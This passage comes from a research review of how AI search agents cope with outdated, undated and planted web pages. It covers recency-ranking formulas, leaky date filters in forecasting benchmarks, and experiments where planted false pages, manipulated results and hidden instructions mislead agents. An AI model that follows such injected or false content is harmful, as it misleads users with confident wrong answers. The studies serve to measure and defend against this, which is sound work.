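In a stricter comparison, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones (*When Retrieval Is Not Enough*). One version contained the current fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete fact. With the obsolete fact present, accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. The two models' 50 wrong answers all gave the obsolete fact.

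This test used invented facts, which probably made it harder. In one example, the first statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one named Thomas Kyd. The supposedly obsolete answer was the true one, so the model's memory supported it. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the old statement from the effect of memory.

Murshed used real facts and found that dates can remove most of the harm caused by outdated statements. The experiment compared two sets of search results that always began with the same current statement, but only one set also included the older versions. When the statements had no dates, the older versions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 98.3% to 32.7%, and that of GLM-4.6 from 97.9% to 68.4%. When each statement showed its year, Qwen scored 98.3% with both sets, and GLM scored 97.2% without the older versions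 and 95.7% with them.

HoH also gave its models dates, but their scores still fell by many points. One reason may be that Murshed's statements were single sentences, each with a year, while HoH used longer extracts, each dated by the last change to any part of the article.

### One old document against a correct memory

Dates help much less when the agent finds only the old page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform policies. In one, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending a 40-year practice of deferring to federal agencies' interpretation of the law. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, then added one short statement of the old position.

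The wording of the prompt had a large effect. With a neutral heading that gave the document's year, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, the shares rose to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, but probably under a similar instruction, so that result doesn't show how often it would follow an old web page in ordinary use. Still, developers who tell their agents to follow retrieved pages over memory may cause such errors.

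The researchers then tested whether models could tell when a document had stopped applying. They took 50 old recommendations and asked about each one twice, once with a date when it was still valid and once with a later date when it was not. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B correctly switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47.

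A publication date doesn't show when advice expired, so the models could have switched reliably only if they already knew about the change. In Murshed's test, they could compare two dates and choose the later one. An agent that finds both the 2023 fare table and this year's can do the same, but one that finds only the 2023 table has to suspect that a newer one exists.

### Search agents in 2026

Of these newer studies, *Retrieved but Not Read* comes closest to ordinary web search. Walters and colleagues used 225 facts that had changed since mid-February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own search tool, then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same ten results for each question, always including a page with the current answer.

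The agents scored much higher than the models in HoH. On plain questions, between 85.8% and 95.4% of their answers were correct, excluding questions they declined to answer. The scores aren't directly comparable, because HoH subtracted points for wrong answers and didn't guarantee that the current page would be among the results.

Agents gave outdated answers more often when they read only the snippets in the list of results. Across all types of question, they did so in 6.4% of these cases, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. The gap was largest for questions about sport, such as which club a footballer plays for, where the open models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time from snippets alone and 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened. When Luna used its own search tool, it answered from snippets in more than half of its searches.

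Agents may open fewer pages for certain kinds of questions, so these figures alone don't prove that reading the page prevents the error. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. The researchers asked models to check 50 outdated claims about players' clubs. When Gemma-4-31B had to find the right page itself, it accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the page in the prompt, it accepted none. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16 when it had to find the page itself.

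To see why some models still failed when given the page, Walters and colleagues examined how three of them processed the text, layer by layer. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club was the likelier answer at first, but the old one became likelier in the final layers. This order is consistent with the page making the new answer more likely without making the old one unlikely enough, but doesn't prove that this was the cause.

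Readers could have caught many of the outdated answers by opening the cited link. When the researchers asked for a source and the agent gave an outdated answer, 27 of the 33 citations for the claim led to a page that contradicted it. In the PayPal example, however, the cited page was itself out of date.

### Which changes are hardest to notice

Some facts change on a schedule, such as census figures or fares that change every spring. An agent that knows the schedule can tell that a 2023 fare table is probably out of date even if it finds nothing newer. A planned event can also make many pages obsolete at once, as the Vietnamese administrative reform behind *ViAdminShift* did.

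Other facts change without notice, for example when someone dies, a shop closes or a doctors' association withdraws its advice. Nothing on the old page shows that it needs checking, and the agent has no date on which to expect a change. But a search can usually find evidence of the change, such as an obituary or a new guideline.

Corrections are probably the hardest changes to notice. A page's author may have misread a figure and fixed it later, or a journal may have retracted a study. The earlier page was misleading from the start rather than obsolete, but the agent still finds an old statement that someone has since replaced. There was no event in the world for a news search to find. Asking which version was valid on a given date doesn't help either, because the old one was never valid.

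No study here compares the three kinds directly. Murshed left out corrections, and HoH can't separate them from other changes, because fixing a wrong figure on Wikipedia produces the same kind of edit as updating a figure that has changed. Suppose the parish council typed £8 instead of £18 in its fare table and quietly corrected it a week later. A travel blogger who copied the table before the fix may have published a page that is newer than the council's original PDF, gives a precise fare and cites the council.

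## Retrieval that takes dates into account

An agent can compare an old fare table with a new one only if the search returns both. Developers have therefore added dates to the prompt, the search, the ranking formula and the query. All these methods rely on the dates attached to pages, which are often missing or wrong on the open web.

### Dates in the prompt

The simplest method leaves the search unchanged and shows the model a date beside each result. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced an early version, FreshPrompt, along with a set of questions involving fast-changing facts or false premises.

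Showing dates to the model worked well in Murshed's experiment, where the results always included the current statement. But dates can't help if the current page ranks fortieth and the model never sees it.

### Date filters

A date filter removes results outside a chosen range before the model reads them. For a question about July 2022, it would remove every page dated after that month. For a question about current fares, it might keep only pages from the past year.

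Date filters are easy to get right when every document has a reliable date. Grofsky (2026), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested one on artificial security logs, and it never returned a document from after the cutoff. Grofsky points out that this only confirms that the filter does what its code specifies.

A filter also has a sharp cutoff. With a limit of 365 days, it removes a fare table from 370 days ago even if the fares still apply, but keeps a travel blog from 360 days ago. If it removes all undated pages, the agent loses the parish council's PDF, but if it keeps them all, any old page without a date gets through.

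### Recency priors and a worked example

A recency prior avoids the hard edge by lowering a page's score gradually as the page ages. Grofsky combines similarity and age in one formula:

score = a × similarity + (1 − a) × 0.5^(age / half-life)

Similarity measures how closely the page's meaning matches the query's. The weight a sets how much similarity counts compared with age, and the half-life is the age at which the recency part falls to one half. The defaults are a = 0.7 and a half-life of 14 days.

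Suppose a search for the Saint Brannock bicycle fare finds three pages. Page A is last year's fare table, page B is a notice of new fares from last week, and page C is a news report from today about the electric ferry, which barely mentions bicycles. With the default values, page B scores

0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.5^(7/14) = 0.490 + 0.212 = 0.702.

The scores of all three pages, with the default half-life and a longer one, are:

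| Page | Similarity | Age | Score, 14-day half-life | Score, 365-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, last year's fare table | 0.82 | 400 days | 0.574 | 0.714 |
| B, notice of new fares | 0.70 | 7 days | 0.702 | 0.786 |
| C, news about the ferry | 0.60 | 0 days | 0.720 | 0.720 |

With the 14-day half-life, the news report ranks first because the notice loses almost a third of its recency points in a week. The notice ranks first with the 365-day half-life, and with any other half-life between about 18 and 820 days. Beyond that, the old fare table ranks above it. A 14-day half-life may suit breaking news, but it is far too short for fares that change once a year.

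The weight matters as much as the half-life. With a = 0.7, a page from today gets 0.3 points more than a very old one, the same as it would gain from a 0.43 increase in similarity (0.3 / 0.7). That is large compared with the spread in one of Grofsky's collections, where the similarity scores of relevant documents had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.10 on each topic. Language models that rerank results may also favour newer dates without being told to, in which case freshness would count twice.

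The formula cannot identify which fare is valid, whatever its settings. If page B were a blog post that repeated an old fare, and the fares in page A still applied, the scores would be the same.

### A test on vulnerability records

Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 public records of software vulnerabilities, published between June 2025 and March 2026. Five queries asked for the newest records on a topic, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". A query counted as a success if the newest relevant record appeared in the top ten. The ranks of that record were:

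| Topic | Similarity only | a = 0.7 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 90 | 5 | 2 |
| Buffer overflow | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 439 | 57 | 25 |
| Privilege escalation | 2,173 | 314 | 104 |
| Share of queries in the top ten | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The formula ranked the newest record higher in every case, but two of the five were so dissimilar to the query that even a heavy weight on recency left them outside the top ten. The results also became less relevant as they became fresher. The share of top-ten results containing the topic's keywords fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with a = 0.7 and 68% with a = 0.3.

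A simpler method took the 50 most similar records and sorted them by date. It succeeded on only one query, because the newest relevant record was among those 50 only once. Any system that only reranks the results of a first search has the same limit. Grofsky concludes that the system must already use dates when it picks its candidates.

The rise from 0.00 to 0.60 reflects three of five queries, and Grofsky chose the best setting by trying several on those same queries. The settings also don't transfer well. On a collection of 849,579 computer logon records, the default values never brought one of the newest relevant records into the top ten, but a = 0.3 with a three-day half-life did so for both test queries. HoH's recency formula also lost some current documents along with the outdated ones.

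The vulnerability test also suits the method unusually well, because the user wants the newest record and each record has an official publication date. By contrast, the newest page that mentions a ferry fare may be a copy of an old page.

### Question routers and flexible date windows

A question about who ran Twitter in 2022 needs evidence from that year, so a preference for new pages would make the search worse. A question router sorts questions before the search so the system can handle each kind differently. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) presents TempoRAG, which uses such a router. It determines whether to search at all, and whether the question is about the present, a past date or no particular time.

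For questions about the past, TempoRAG then keeps only passages within a date window. The window starts at about four months on either side of the target for an exact date, one year for a bare year, and five years for a decade. If the window for a bare year contains no passage, its half-width h grows to 1.5h + 0.25, from 1 year to 1.75, then 2.875, and then the maximum of 4. If a passage states a range, such as "from 2014 to 2018", every date within the range counts as a perfect match.

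The researchers compared TempoRAG with three simpler search systems on three sets of questions. One system ignored dates, one kept only passages from within two years of the target year, and one lowered a passage's score gradually with its distance from the target year. On 77 questions generated from templates, TempoRAG scored 0.948 and the system with the two-year window scored 0.935, a difference of one question. The table covers the other two sets. One has 193 questions about six subjects, such as chief executives of Apple and presidents of Brazil, and the other has 500 questions from TimeQA, an existing set based on Wikipedia. For TimeQA, the table gives a looser measure, mostly whether the sentence the system selected contains the answer.

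| System | Six subjects, exact answers | TimeQA, answer in the selected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 0.332 | 0.260 |
| Gradual decay by year | 0.358 | 0.234 |
| Fixed window of two years either side | 0.684 | 0.270 |
| TempoRAG | 0.762 | 0.296 |

On the six subjects, a fixed window doubled the score of the system without dates. TempoRAG answered another 15 questions correctly and lost none, but its two distinctive parts, the router and the flexible window, don't seem to be the reason. The score stayed at 0.762 when Agarwal and colleagues switched off the router, and also when they replaced the flexible window with a fixed one.

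The TempoRAG paper credits most of the system's gains to two other parts, a filter that keeps only passages about the right subject and a rule for choosing sentences. But the fixed-window system also had both, so they can't explain the gap between the two systems. The gap more likely comes from the final ranking, where TempoRAG sorts the remaining passages mainly by how well their dates fit and the fixed-window system sorts them mainly by similarity.

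On TimeQA, the difference between TempoRAG and the fixed window could be due to chance (p = 0.117). Bad dates are part of the problem. About 11% of the passages had a placeholder date of 1 January 1970, and another 11% had the birth year of the person they described, so a date window can easily remove the right passage. The system with gradual decay did worse than the one without dates, but it also lacked the second ranking step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decay.

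The systems all extracted answers from text with fixed rules instead of writing them with a language model, so the scores measure whether the search found usable evidence, not how well a modern agent would answer. For TimeQA, the systems searched only passages from pages already attached to the questions, which is much easier than searching the web.

### How routers learn what "current" means

TempoRAG's original router skipped the search only for questions that contained phrases from a hand-written list, such as "2 + 2" or "days are in a week". Agarwal and colleagues tried to replace the list with a trained model, and their first attempt shows how a router can appear to handle time correctly when it doesn't.

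They labelled about 80,000 training questions with simple text patterns. On new questions, the trained router matched the pattern-based labels almost perfectly. But it handled only 12 of 36 questions they wrote without the usual cues, such as questions about the present that never used the word "current", correctly. In the full system, the router skipped the search for 26 of the 77 template questions, and the system failed on 16 questions that it had answered correctly with the hand-written rules.

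For the second attempt, a language model labelled the questions instead. Of the questions that named a given year from 2015 to 2021, it wrongly labelled between 17% and 63% as being about the present, depending on the year. The resulting router treated "In 2022, who held the position of CEO of Twitter / X?" as a question about the current chief executive. The researchers fixed this with a rule that any question about a stated year up to 2024 is historical. The final router handled 29 of the 36 questions correctly and matched the hand-written rules on all 770 test questions.

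The rule will become outdated, because a question about 2025 is now historical too. Someone has to keep updating the cutoff, or the router has to calculate it from the current date.

### Adding dates to the query

An agent can also add the date to its search query, as ChatGPT now often does with the current year. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *TimelyRAG* that this can make results worse. They tested searches on regulations, whose successive versions differ in only a few clauses, using 12,000 artificial questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service.

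The table shows how well each method ranked the right documents in the top five, on a scale from 0 to 1. All but one of the methods started from the results of BM25, a standard keyword search method. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, reordered a list of candidates whose source the paper doesn't specify.

| Method | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Dates added to the query | 0.149 |
| Filter by effective date | 0.168 |
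| Language model reranks the results | 0.195 |
| Plain keyword search | 0.209 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 |
| Filter with the correct dates supplied | 0.332 |

Adding dates to the query lowered the score by more than a quarter. This is probably because keyword search matches documents that contain the date, and the right document may have been in force on that date without mentioning it. For example, a rule that applied from March 2022 to December 2024 may not contain "June 2023". Adding the current year may do less harm on the web, where many pages include it.

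The ordinary date filter also did worse than plain keyword search, but a filter given the correct dates did best of all. Filtering by date was therefore sound, but the rules for working out the dates probably removed valid documents.

TimelyRAG itself works by reranking. A standard search first picks a list of candidates, and the system then scores each one on both similarity and time. It treats the date on which a document entered the collection separately from the validity interval of the clause that answers the question. If the clause applies from date s to date e, and the question concerns date q, the main distance in time is

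distance = 0 if s ≤ q ≤ e, and otherwise the smaller of |q − s| and |q − e|.

For fares valid from 1 April to 31 October, a question about 15 July has a distance of zero and one about 10 November has a distance of ten days. A document's score falls as the distance grows. The system also counts the other gaps between dates, such as the one between the question and the document's arrival in the collection. If it can't find a validity interval, it uses the arrival date. It excludes documents that arrived after the user asked the question.

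This approach can choose an older version when it is the right one. One of the benchmark's examples is a university that lets students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules. A recency prior would favour the new rules, which are the wrong version for a student who enrolled in 2020.

The researchers used a language model to write the benchmark and made sure that the documents contained the necessary dates, so TimelyRAG had better information than a web agent usually gets. Even the filter given the correct dates scored only 0.332, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty had little to do with dates.

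### Turning vague phrases into dates

Many texts give inexact dates, such as "in the summer of 1914" or "a few years after the war", which an ordinary date filter can't use. *DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model converts these into date ranges. The model works out which period the question concerns, then estimates the period that each retrieved passage covers. The system keeps the passages whose periods overlap with the question's, and retrieves more if too few remain.

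In one example, a user asks for important events of the Cold War before 1975. Of the first five passages, the system removes three about the late 1970s and the 1980s. It keeps one about the 1970s because part of the decade fits. It also keeps one that compares the Cold War with the Napoleonic era. This passage is unlikely to help, but the model estimated that it covers 1799 to 1991, which overlaps with the period of almost any question about modern history.

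For their test, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had GPT-4o replace the exact dates with vague phrases. They then measured how often the first five results included at least one passage from the right period:

| System | Exact dates | Vague dates |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, keyword search | 0.557 | 0.459 |
| MPNet, search by meaning | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| BGE, search by meaning | 0.790 | 0.743 |
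| DeFuzzRAG with Llama 2 7B | 0.813 | 0.777 |

Chen and colleagues report a gain of 15.7%, which matches DeFuzzRAG's relative improvement from 0.671 to 0.777 over MPNet, the search method it is built on. Switching from MPNet to BGE would have achieved about two thirds of that gain without any date processing. DeFuzzRAG also took 2.3 seconds per query, compared with 0.7 for MPNet and 1.1 for BGE.

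The questions in this test are about history, where an event's period never changes. Finding a current fare is harder for an agent. If a page lists fares as valid "until further notice", a language model can't infer the end date from the text, because the operator hadn't decided it when the page was written.

### Three dates for one page

The methods so far assume that a page's date shows when its content was true. But at least three times matter for a page: its publication date, the date of its last edit, and its validity interval, which is the period during which the fact on the page is true.

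Suppose the ferry operator publishes a fare page on 10 February 2026. The fares are valid from 1 April to 31 October, and on 12 May someone corrects a phone number. In March, this is the newest page about the ferry, but its fares don't apply yet. In July, the fares are valid, although the page is five months old. In November, they have expired, and the edit in May doesn't change that. A recency prior based on the publication date or the last edit would lower the page's score gradually, with no sudden change on 1 April or 31 October.

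Search tools often provide only one date for a page and don't always make clear which kind it is. It may even be the date of an event the page describes. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found in *ForecastGym* that only 36.8% of about 102,000 web documents had any publication date. Of those that did, 6.7% had a date later than the day the researchers retrieved them. Most of these were pages about upcoming events, such as sports matches, and carried the date of the event. The share of results with a date also varied by search service, from 0% for Tavily to 56% for Parallel at the last collection for each question.

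Websites also rewrite pages without changing their dates. A sports site may publish a preview of a match and later replace it with the result at the same address. The page then gives the result under a date from before the match. The same practice can hide a good page from an ordinary user. If the ferry operator created its fare page in 2019 and updated it yesterday, a filter for pages published in the past month may remove the best source available.

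### Date filters compared with live capture

Tao and colleagues measured how much newer information gets through date filters. They studied forecasting agents, which search the web and estimate the probability of future events. To test such an agent quickly, researchers often ask about an event that has already happened and use a date filter to hide everything published after a chosen date. If the filter fails, the agent can read the outcome.

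*ForecastGym* compares this method with saving the search results on the day itself. Let W_t be everything on the web up to time t, and let S(Q, W) be the results of the queries Q on the web W. A search at a later time T with a date filter gives

E_date = {d in S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t},

the results from the later web whose stated dates are no later than t. A search at time t gives

E_live = S(Q_t, W_t), which is always part of W_t.

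The filtered set leaves out undated pages, even if anyone could have read them at time t, and includes pages rewritten after t if they kept their old dates. The live set has neither problem, because whatever a search returned at time t must have existed then. It also preserves the original ranking. Today's search engine might rank even perfect copies of the old pages differently, for example by moving a once-obscure page to the top because later events made it important.

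From 14 September 2026, the researchers collected results from four search services every two days for two weeks. The results covered 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Once the outcomes were known, they reran two of the original queries for each of 60 questions, with and without each service's date filter. A language model given the outcomes checked the results for information from after the original search.

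| Results | Results with later information, no filter | With filter | Questions with the outcome all but stated, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% |
| Exa | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% |
| Serper | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% |
| Parallel | 37% | not available | 90% | not available |

The filters removed some of the later information, but for 43% to 92% of the questions they still let through enough to nearly reveal the outcome. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the cutoff but kept undated ones, which made up 61% of the results. Serper, which returns Google's results, still included some pages dated after the cutoff. Tavily attached no dates to its results, so outsiders can't check how its filter works. Most of the pages with later information were final scores, earnings reports and lists of software changes.

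The language model may have misjudged some pages, but a control suggests that this wasn't the main cause. When the model checked Tavily results that the researchers had saved before the events, it flagged 3% of them and marked the outcome as revealed for 10% of the questions. Most of these cases were false alarms or facts that were already public at the time.

The leaks made the forecasts look much better than they were. Tao and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the saved Tavily results, 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's. Its score of 0.194 with Serper's was not a statistically significant improvement on the saved results.

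Any benchmark that uses a date filter to recreate the web of the past may overstate an agent's ability in this way. In everyday searches, a date filter can instead mislead the agent by returning a page that has been updated but still carries its old date. Suppose a passenger claiming a refund asks what the bicycle fare was in June. An agent that filters for pages from June may find the operator's page, still dated June but showing the fare that came into force in September.

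### Checking the text instead of the date

One remedy is to read each page and judge whether its text fits the date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) applied this check to 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. The system searched Google through Serper with the date filter on, then downloaded the current version of each page and had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, review it. The model was given neither the question nor the answer, so the outcome could not influence its decisions.

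The reviewer first removed menus, advertisements and lists of recommended articles, because an old article may have today's headlines beside it. It then decided whether the remaining text could have existed before 1 July. It allowed forecasts and announcements of future events if they could have appeared before that date. If the timing was unclear, the reviewer could search the web for more information. The system withheld the page if doubt remained.

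In the runs that used only web search, all 302,561 pages had passed Google's date filter, but the reviewer still withheld 16.0% of them for revealing later information. The total counts a page each time a search returned it. Tao and colleagues found a similar rate, 17%, for Serper's filtered results. The two studies used different questions and reviewers, which makes the agreement more convincing, though part of it may be coincidence.

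To check the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had it judge 3,087 pages twice, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The decisions agreed for 95.7% of pages. Only 14 pages passed at low effort but were judged at high effort to contain later information. This test compares a model with itself, so it can't reveal mistakes the model makes both times.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined several protections against leaks of later information to another forecasting agent. The search engine filtered by date, a language model checked the results, the data tools returned no figures from after the cutoff, and the system blocked the websites that published the outcomes. A second model still found information from after the cutoff in 1.5% of the remaining results. That is far lower than the rates with a date filter alone, though it includes only the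 leaks that the second model detected.

These reviewers have an easier task than an agent looking for current facts. They check whether a text is too new, which a final score or a mention of a later event can show. A page that is too old often contains nothing to show that it is outdated.

Searching saved copies avoids the need to judge each page. Wang and colleagues also built an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026, along with 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. Agents that used only this archive improved about four fifths as much as they did with both the archive and the screened web. But the archive contains only what someone chose to collect in advance, here mostly English-language news, so it would be unlikely to include a parish council's fare table.

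## Misleading pages among accurate ones

A search for the Saint Brannock ferry fare may return both this year's fare table and a ticket reseller's invented fare. The agent can then check the false page against a correct one, which it can't do in a data void. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some agents almost never followed the false page and others nearly always did.

### One false page at the top of the results

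*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used GPT-5 to write four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and court cases in them are fictional, so no model could have learned about them in training. The researchers also put each question to GPT-5 four times without search tools and removed any that it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions. About 43% of the sites were unreliable by design, but several independent articles supported each true answer.

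The agents could search, which returned ten titles with snippets, and open articles, for up to 100 rounds. In the standard condition, the search ranked articles by relevance. In the other, the researchers put one planted page, written for that question, at the top of the first results. The accurate articles remained available. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition:

| Model | Correct, standard search | Correct, planted page first |
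|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. A planted page gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist and described the correct figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read only the planted page and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

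The planted page hardly changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the page and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell, so it would not have helped a user spot the wrong answers. Long searches could fail too. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

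People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions correctly in the standard condition and 93% with the planted page. The instructions warned both people and agents that some sources were unreliable. But the sample came from a single world, and the paper doesn't state how many people took part. Each question also appeared in both conditions, so a participant may have remembered the answer. Shah and Ozgur present the result only as evidence that the questions can be solved.

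### What an invented web can show

Because the web is invented, memory can't explain the results, and the researchers know every correct answer. The two conditions differ by only one page, so that page must have caused the drop. This would be hard to establish on the live web, where pages and rankings keep changing.

Unlike the agents in this test, an agent on the real web may know which publishers are reliable or remember enough about a subject to doubt a strange claim. The test is therefore closest to searches on recent or obscure subjects and probably exaggerates the danger for well-known ones. A language model wrote all the articles, so the true and false ones may be more alike than real pages are. Every planted page answered the exact question and ranked first, so the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would come across such a page.

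The low scores in the standard condition, which had no planted page, are also puzzling. GPT-4o answered 27.2% of the questions correctly, and o4-mini answered almost none. Misleading evidence can't explain this, and formatting errors can't either, because more than 99% of the answers had the required format.

All six models are from OpenAI, which has since replaced them all. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The figures show how badly that generation could fail, but they don't measure how often current agents fail.

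### False pages among real search results

Dong and colleagues used real search results instead. Their agents received five Google results for an ordinary question, plus one unreliable page written by a language model. The page described something that had supposedly happened after the models' training ended, so the agents could not refute it from memory alone. It appeared only in the first search, so the agents had a chance to find better evidence later.

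The 300 test cases covered misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions, with 60 of each. A run counted as a failure if the model gave the harmful answer that the misleading page was meant to produce. The highest failure rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest set-up, where a program searched for the user's exact words and gave the results to the model. The lowest was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it chose its own searches.

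The models resisted hidden instructions better than they resisted false content. In a deep-research set-up, they followed hidden instructions in 10.5% of runs on average but repeated misinformation in 57.1%. The misled answers also seemed no less useful. When the models chose their own searches, a grader judging only how useful the answers seemed gave them an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable page and 91.4 without it.

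These tests date from September to November 2025. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept a case only if the page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of their observations on the real web give a better idea of the everyday risk. Of 8,933 top-ranked results for typical queries, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly poor sites. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 health questions with and without search, its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

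In June 2026, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen et al.) tested 13 newer models on 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each request had six versions in which manipulated results replaced up to three of the ten search results, giving 264 cases per model. An agent failed if it recommended the product or service that the manipulated results promoted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in none of the cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later release, still failed in 25.8%.

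The type of manipulation mattered about as much as the model:

| What the manipulated results contained | Average failure rate, 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 0.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the snippet only | 1.2% |
| One page that looked authoritative | 14.2% |
| Several pages that seemed independent | 24.8% |
| Several pages that cited one another | 37.2% |

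These rates leave out answers that moved towards the false claim without recommending the product. When pages cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still moved towards the claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same model's answer to unmanipulated results. The share was 2.5% with hidden commands, which almost never worked, so random variation may account for about 2.5 percentage points of the 15.0%.

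Models also overrated the credibility of their own misled answers. On the consumer technology questions, they rated these answers at 0.61 on average, while a separate grader, GPT-5.4-mini, gave them 0.30. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the false pages and was one of the 13 models tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its verdicts on a sample of answers, which makes bias less likely.

### False conclusions in research reports

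A deep-research agent reads many more sources than an ordinary search agent, which should give it more chances to notice a false one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this in July with 100 research tasks. They prepared one false conclusion for each task and had a language model write documents that supported it. They kept 5,933 documents, all of which five models with search tools had independently judged false. One set described a nonexistent feature of the chemistry program Gaussian and included invented test results.

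The researchers ran two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. Without the false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one false document available, 54.7% of reports adopted the conclusion as their own finding. Reports that only mentioned or rejected the claim did not count as adopting it.

An agent can adopt a false conclusion only if it first finds a false document. The share of reports that adopt one is therefore

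adoption = (share of tasks in which the agent retrieves a false document) × (share of those in which it then adopts the conclusion).

With Intern-S1-Pro as the model and up to three false documents available, DeerFlow retrieved false documents in 94.0% of tasks and adopted their conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks. WebThinker retrieved them in 72.0% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. WebThinker did better mainly because it retrieved the false documents less often. With Qwen3.5-397B, both systems retrieved them in nearly every task, but WebThinker adopted the false conclusion less often, in 51% of cases compared with 62% for DeerFlow.

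These systems used three of the five models that had judged every document false. The models could recognise a false document when that was their only task, but often relied on it while writing a report about something else. Dong and colleagues describe a similar gap in GPT-4.1-mini, which could identify some unreliable pages when asked but followed such pages when working as an agent.

In some of the tasks, the agent may have had no accurate page to compare with the false one, because real websites seldom state that a software feature does not exist. Such cases are closer to a data void than to a search that returns two conflicting ferry fares.

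### Position, timing and appearance

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the first search result too much, but they tested only that position. The later studies found that rank had little effect. Chen and colleagues moved the manipulated results to the top, middle or bottom of the list for Gemini 3 Flash and found no significant difference. Zhu and colleagues measured adoption at 66.2% with the false documents at the front of the list and 64.5% with them at the back. Rank may still have mattered in the invented worlds, where agents saw only titles and snippets when choosing which articles to open.

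The timing of a false document made a much larger difference. Adoption was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 44.2% when they could appear in later ones. It rose to 85.5% when they arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. An early document may lose influence as the agent finds other evidence, but the agent does no further checks on one that arrives after the last search.

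Zhu and colleagues also varied how the documents looked while keeping the false conclusion the same. Agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents resembled research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. When the supposed publisher was an obscure institution rather than a prestigious one, adoption fell from 61.0% to 46.2% in the open systems and from 54% to 8% in Google's Gemini Deep Research.

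*DeepStress*, also from July 2026, separates how trustworthy a document looks from whether it is true. A language model wrote one document for each search, and the researchers controlled whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and was factually correct. They varied one property at a time across 33,600 runs with 12 agent systems and 400 questions.

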